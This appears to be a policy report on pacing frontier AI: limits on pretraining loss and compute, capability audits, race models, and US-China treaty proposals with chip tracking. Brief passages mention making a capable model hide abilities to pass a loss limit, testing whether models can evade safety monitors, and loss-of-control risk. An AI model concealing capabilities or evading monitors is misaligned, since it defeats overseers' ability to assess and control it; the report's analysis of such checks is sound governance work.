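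Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer needs only 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 operations about 15 months earlier.

A legislature could divide the threshold by six every year to keep up. After three years the threshold would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover many small companies and perhaps some universities. Covering them might be justified if their models were as dangerous as today's frontier models, but it would give inspectors far more developers to watch.

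### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of q, the loss for that word is −ln q, which is 0.69 when q is 50% and 0.11 when q is 90%. The published figures are averages over many words or parts of words. Researchers also use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss.

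Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to go below a common limit on loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would also slow a company that found a more efficient way to pretrain its models.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code and the sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain.

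Loss has an important weakness as a limit, because it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Much of that learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for solving problems. The table gives figures from Faisal's account of Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results.

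| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that such a limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

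A company could also cheat by making a capable model look bad at prediction. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text that contains one. Auditors would easily notice that, but to catch subtler tricks they might have to read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several words at once, would be hard to classify as cheating.

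Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. If someone stole those discoveries, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. They would still welcome the limit, because it would slow development for a while and companies could add to it later. Their case is convincing if companies do keep adding to the limit, but a permanent limit on loss alone would mostly shift the race to reinforcement learning.

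### Measuring what a model can do

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score for the fully trained model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the results. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry people, but they are harder to carry out.

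Capability tests quickly become too easy. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure without writing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Someone has to keep producing harder tests, and a law that named a fixed set would soon be out of date.

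Another option is to limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain that companies would try to relabel this work as something else. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no room for extra safety research. A narrower definition would have to classify work such as RLHF, which served both safety and capability. An inspector would have to see what each large job on the company's processors was for.

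### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

Rivals can also learn from inspection how far ahead or behind they are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who concedes that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

Armstrong and colleagues had found that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested how far that finding depends on the assumption that the best performer always wins. Their model has two players. As in the earlier race, a player's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, but now luck matters too. Player 1 wins with probability

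1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_1 − k_2)))

The number m measures how strongly performance determines the winner. When m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
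| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |

The chance of disaster again depends on the winner's safety level, and e is again the enmity between the players.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare players who know no one's capabilities, only their own, or their rivals' as well. The race is never more dangerous when players know no one's capabilities than in the other two cases. But real developers usually have some idea of their own progress, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public.

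Public knowledge of capabilities can have opposite effects, depending on how the players compare. If they learn that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With m at 6 and e at 0.9, the level is 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63%. If they learn that one is a full point ahead, the leader can choose complete safety. The other still takes risks but has only about a 15% chance of winning, so the chance of disaster falls to 10%.

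With private knowledge, a player can't rule out a close race, so it takes some risks even when its rival is far ahead or far behind. In one simulation, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and e at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

It is uncertain how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers don't know which algorithms will work. Kaplan's evidence about algorithms therefore slightly favours openness. But if AI takes over AI research, a small lead might grow quickly and become decisive.

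### Revealing safety without revealing capability

The model concerns information about capability. Information about a rival's safety setting works differently, because a company can use it to judge whether its own caution is worthwhile. News that a rival is being careful is enough to make care worthwhile in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help without a penalty for rushing. News that a rival is careless can also do harm. In the race experiment, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so.

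Inspectors can often report on safety while revealing little about capability. In the testing example, they could confirm, without publishing the results, that a firm had tested for nine months. If companies agreed to a limit on loss, an evaluator could certify that a model stayed within the limit without revealing its exact loss.

Some safety information can't be neatly separated from information that helps rivals. Warnings about new dangers can reveal a company's progress, and evidence about how much AI speeds up its research may show rivals how to speed up their own. Evaluators could choose to share such evidence only with a regulator or with one another. The public and rival companies would then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence, so the evaluators' independence from the company would matter even more.

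## Can countries hold one another to safe settings?

A government can fine a domestic firm that tests too little, but no court can fine a government for lowering the legal minimum for testing. A government may lower its minimum, or never set one, because it fears a rival country will build the most powerful AI first. National laws can therefore end a race between companies in one country without ending the race between countries.

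A country that pauses alone doesn't gain much time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused, and that the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years if China paused too.

### How states differ from companies

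Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Two states that distrust each other face the same problem, but with different stakes.

A state has more reason than a company to be careful, because it counts its own citizens' losses. Suppose that in the testing example, a state would bear $15 trillion of a disaster's $50 trillion global cost, while a firm would bear $1 trillion. The first three months of testing are then worth $300 billion to the state, and each further three months are worth half as much as the previous three. If each three months of delay cost the state $23 billion, the same as for a racing firm, the state would require 12 months of testing, while the racing firms would do none.

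But a state also worries about its security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that states have no central authority to protect them, so each relies on its own strength. Losing a race might leave a state unable to defend itself, whereas a company would lose customers. If the state in the example also valued three months of military advantage at $200 billion, it would require only three months of testing, and at $300 billion it would require none.

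Other differences make an agreement easier. The United States and China do most frontier AI development, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the danger at first. Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from making such an agreement, and each can order its own companies to obey. However, nobody can make either country pay a fine, so each has to rely on penalties it can impose on the other.

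### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI.

Plan A is a less restrictive proposal by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* recommends it through a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

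Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats instead of a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

| | Draft agreement | Plan A | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
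| Setting | No training above 10^24 operations; approval required above 10^22; no research that leads towards superintelligence | No rapid acceleration through automated AI research; a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts | No bid for dominance, as rivals judge it |
| Checks | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Open research data centres, chip tracking, audits | Espionage and some openness about data centres |
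| Response to a cheat | Economic sanctions and suppression of the project | Destruction of computing power built since the deal | Anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres |

### Where would the limit be?

The draft agreement's upper limit on training computation is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that amount to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

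Better algorithms would weaken even this limit. If they became six times as efficient every year, as in the earlier estimate, then after three years 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes about 2 × 10^26 today. The draft therefore also bans algorithm research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is harder to enforce, because some of that research needs few chips or none.

Plan A would let capabilities grow but require companies to publish their research, including how they train models and what they do in their research data centres. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let other companies catch up, so that no single project gets far ahead. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that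 each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked.

Open research would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. In the comments on the Plan A announcement, one reader argues that researchers may discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. This reader would rather restrict publication and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objects that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could use it secretly.

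MAIM sets no exact limit on risk, because each state decides for itself when a rival's project is intolerable. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's project ended in domination or loss of control. Attacking the project would stop it but carry a 50% chance of a war in which the state would lose 40, an average loss of 20. The state then gains from attacking only if it sees more than a 20% chance that the project will end badly. A rival could run a 15% risk of catastrophe without provoking an attack. The threat of sabotage might therefore prevent the most reckless projects but still allow settings that are far from safe.

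### Finding the chips

All three approaches depend on knowing what other countries are doing. Frontier AI currently requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only a few companies make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory.

Older chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine several methods:

- Owners would have to report their chips, and investigators would compare these reports with sales records.
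- Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden data centres, partly by monitoring electricity use.
- Whistleblowers could report secret projects.
- A country could demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

The draft would allow at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, they would take about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take only a month and cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Inspectors would therefore have to find sites much smaller than today's largest data centres.

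Countries would also have to know what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to them. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can later do part of this monitoring, so that there could be fewer inspections and fewer limits on harmless uses.

Engineers still have to develop much of this technology, including the verification devices, kits that restrict existing chips to running finished models, and ways to audit a data centre without revealing its secrets. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips, using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan also assumes that countries have about ten years before someone can build large amounts of untrackable computing power. Kokotajlo expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion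 and to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider updating chips to report their location a well-defined technical task. They think it will be much harder to enforce export controls and to verify that owners have scrapped their obsolete chips.

Kokotajlo argues that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. If a government had all of the 1.5% of chips that Plan A failed to track, and the open projects used 20% of theirs for research, the secret project would have about a thirteenth as much computing power for research as the open projects combined. But it could read everything they published and automate its research at full speed while they obeyed the limits. Over ten years, those advantages might make up for the shortage of chips.

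### What happens to a cheat?

Sanctions can work when the two strongest countries agree to pressure a weaker one. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. It could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on some countries that refused to join. It would have much less power over the United States or China if one of them cheated.

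Plan A has a penalty for that case. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed after a tenfold or hundredfold increase, the new race would be much faster than the old one. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The data centres could have kill switches that the rival controls, or the countries could build them abroad. If the United States built in Mongolia and China built in Canada, each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

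The penalty wouldn't apply to hidden chips. If the world's stock of chips grew a hundredfold and 1.5% of it went untracked, the hidden chips would be one and a half times the entire stock before the deal. A country that cheated and held them could start the new race far ahead. Tracking would therefore have to become more complete as the stock grew.

A kill switch also creates dangers. A rival could trigger it by mistake or threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might gain control of it.

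Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states already face something like MAIM, since large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. An attacker could secretly disrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. To lower the risk of war, they recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them. Without that visibility, a state might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

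The threat requires little trust and no signed agreement, but it deters only a project that rivals can find and reach. It therefore gives a determined government a reason to hide its data centres underground or spread them across many sites.

### What made earlier treaties work?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the nearest precedent for a deal between two hostile powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The limit was zero, so a single banned missile would prove a violation.

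The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States tried for several years to change Russia's behaviour, then left the treaty in 2019. Under the treaty, neither country could impose a stronger penalty than ending it.

Missiles were easier to limit by agreement than AI. An inspector can count them, but can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one by looking at a building. Both countries also kept enough other nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so neither staked its survival on the other's honesty. A country that stopped developing AI might feel that it was staking its survival on the honesty of its rivals.

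The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, shows how to bring many countries into an agreement. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips for countries that accept inspections.

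Atmospheric monitoring also helped the protocol survive cheating. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. The chemicals also differed from AI in having substitutes and little military value.

States may cheat on a large scale when nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. This is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research, because biological laboratories, like AI ones, can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment.

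### Where do talks stand in December 2026?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit any safety setting.

President Trump and President Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and an emergency channel in Washington in September. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government had explained which incidents would count. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain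 Unclear* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods could later help the countries define a common minimum. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

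The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said they had agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

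Their most concrete agreement is a military one. According to Bessent, both sides accept that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

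Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Participants in such talks can draft definitions and proposals for governments, and the two sides have already published research on AI terminology.

Wider agreements are also weak. The United Nations decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, neither of which can impose limits. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it exempts national security and China hasn't joined. Trump and Xi's meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

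### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

Sceptics fear that an agreement would help an authoritarian government overtake the United States. American companies would probably obey, because journalists, courts and employees could expose violations. The Chinese government could hide a violation more easily. If it then built the most powerful AI, it might use that AI to dominate other countries and make its rule permanent.

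Supporters of a treaty reply that it would slow China as well, and that the United States could leave if inspectors found cheating. This reply depends on how reliably inspectors can detect cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and possibly expose secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction too high.

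Kokotajlo thinks the United States could begin alone and then invite China to match its rules. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Suppose China is six months behind and would slow to half speed once it caught up and had nobody to follow. If the United States stopped for a year, China would catch up after six months and finish the year three months ahead. The United States would lose less ground than if China kept going at full speed, but it would still lose its lead. A short or partial slowdown would be much safer for the United States than a long pause.

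American companies also have far more money for chips than Chinese companies do. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee on competition with China, compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. This advantage gives the United States leverage in negotiations, but it may also persuade American officials that they can win without an agreement.

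Inspections can show whether both sides are obeying a deal, but the countries would still have to agree on who gains from it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

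The United States and China will each judge a deal against what they expect from a race. Suppose that the gains from advanced AI are worth 100 in total, that a disaster would leave both countries with nothing, and that a deal would remove the danger. Both think a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. If the race went well, the United States would expect to get 70 and China 30, so racing is worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China. Both would do better under any deal that gives the United States between 56 and 76 and China the rest.

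Now suppose the United States expects to get 80 and puts the risk at only 10%, while China expects 40 and still puts the risk at 20%. The United States will demand at least 72 and China at least 32. These demands add up to 104, so no division satisfies both, even if inspections are perfect. Stronger shared evidence of the danger could make a deal possible again. If both countries put the risk at 20%, their demands would fall to 64 and 32, leaving 4 to share.

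A division that suits both sides today may not last. Under Plan A, China would learn from American research and could later break the deal from a stronger position. Destroying the new data centres would take away the chips but not what China had learned. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of a total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.
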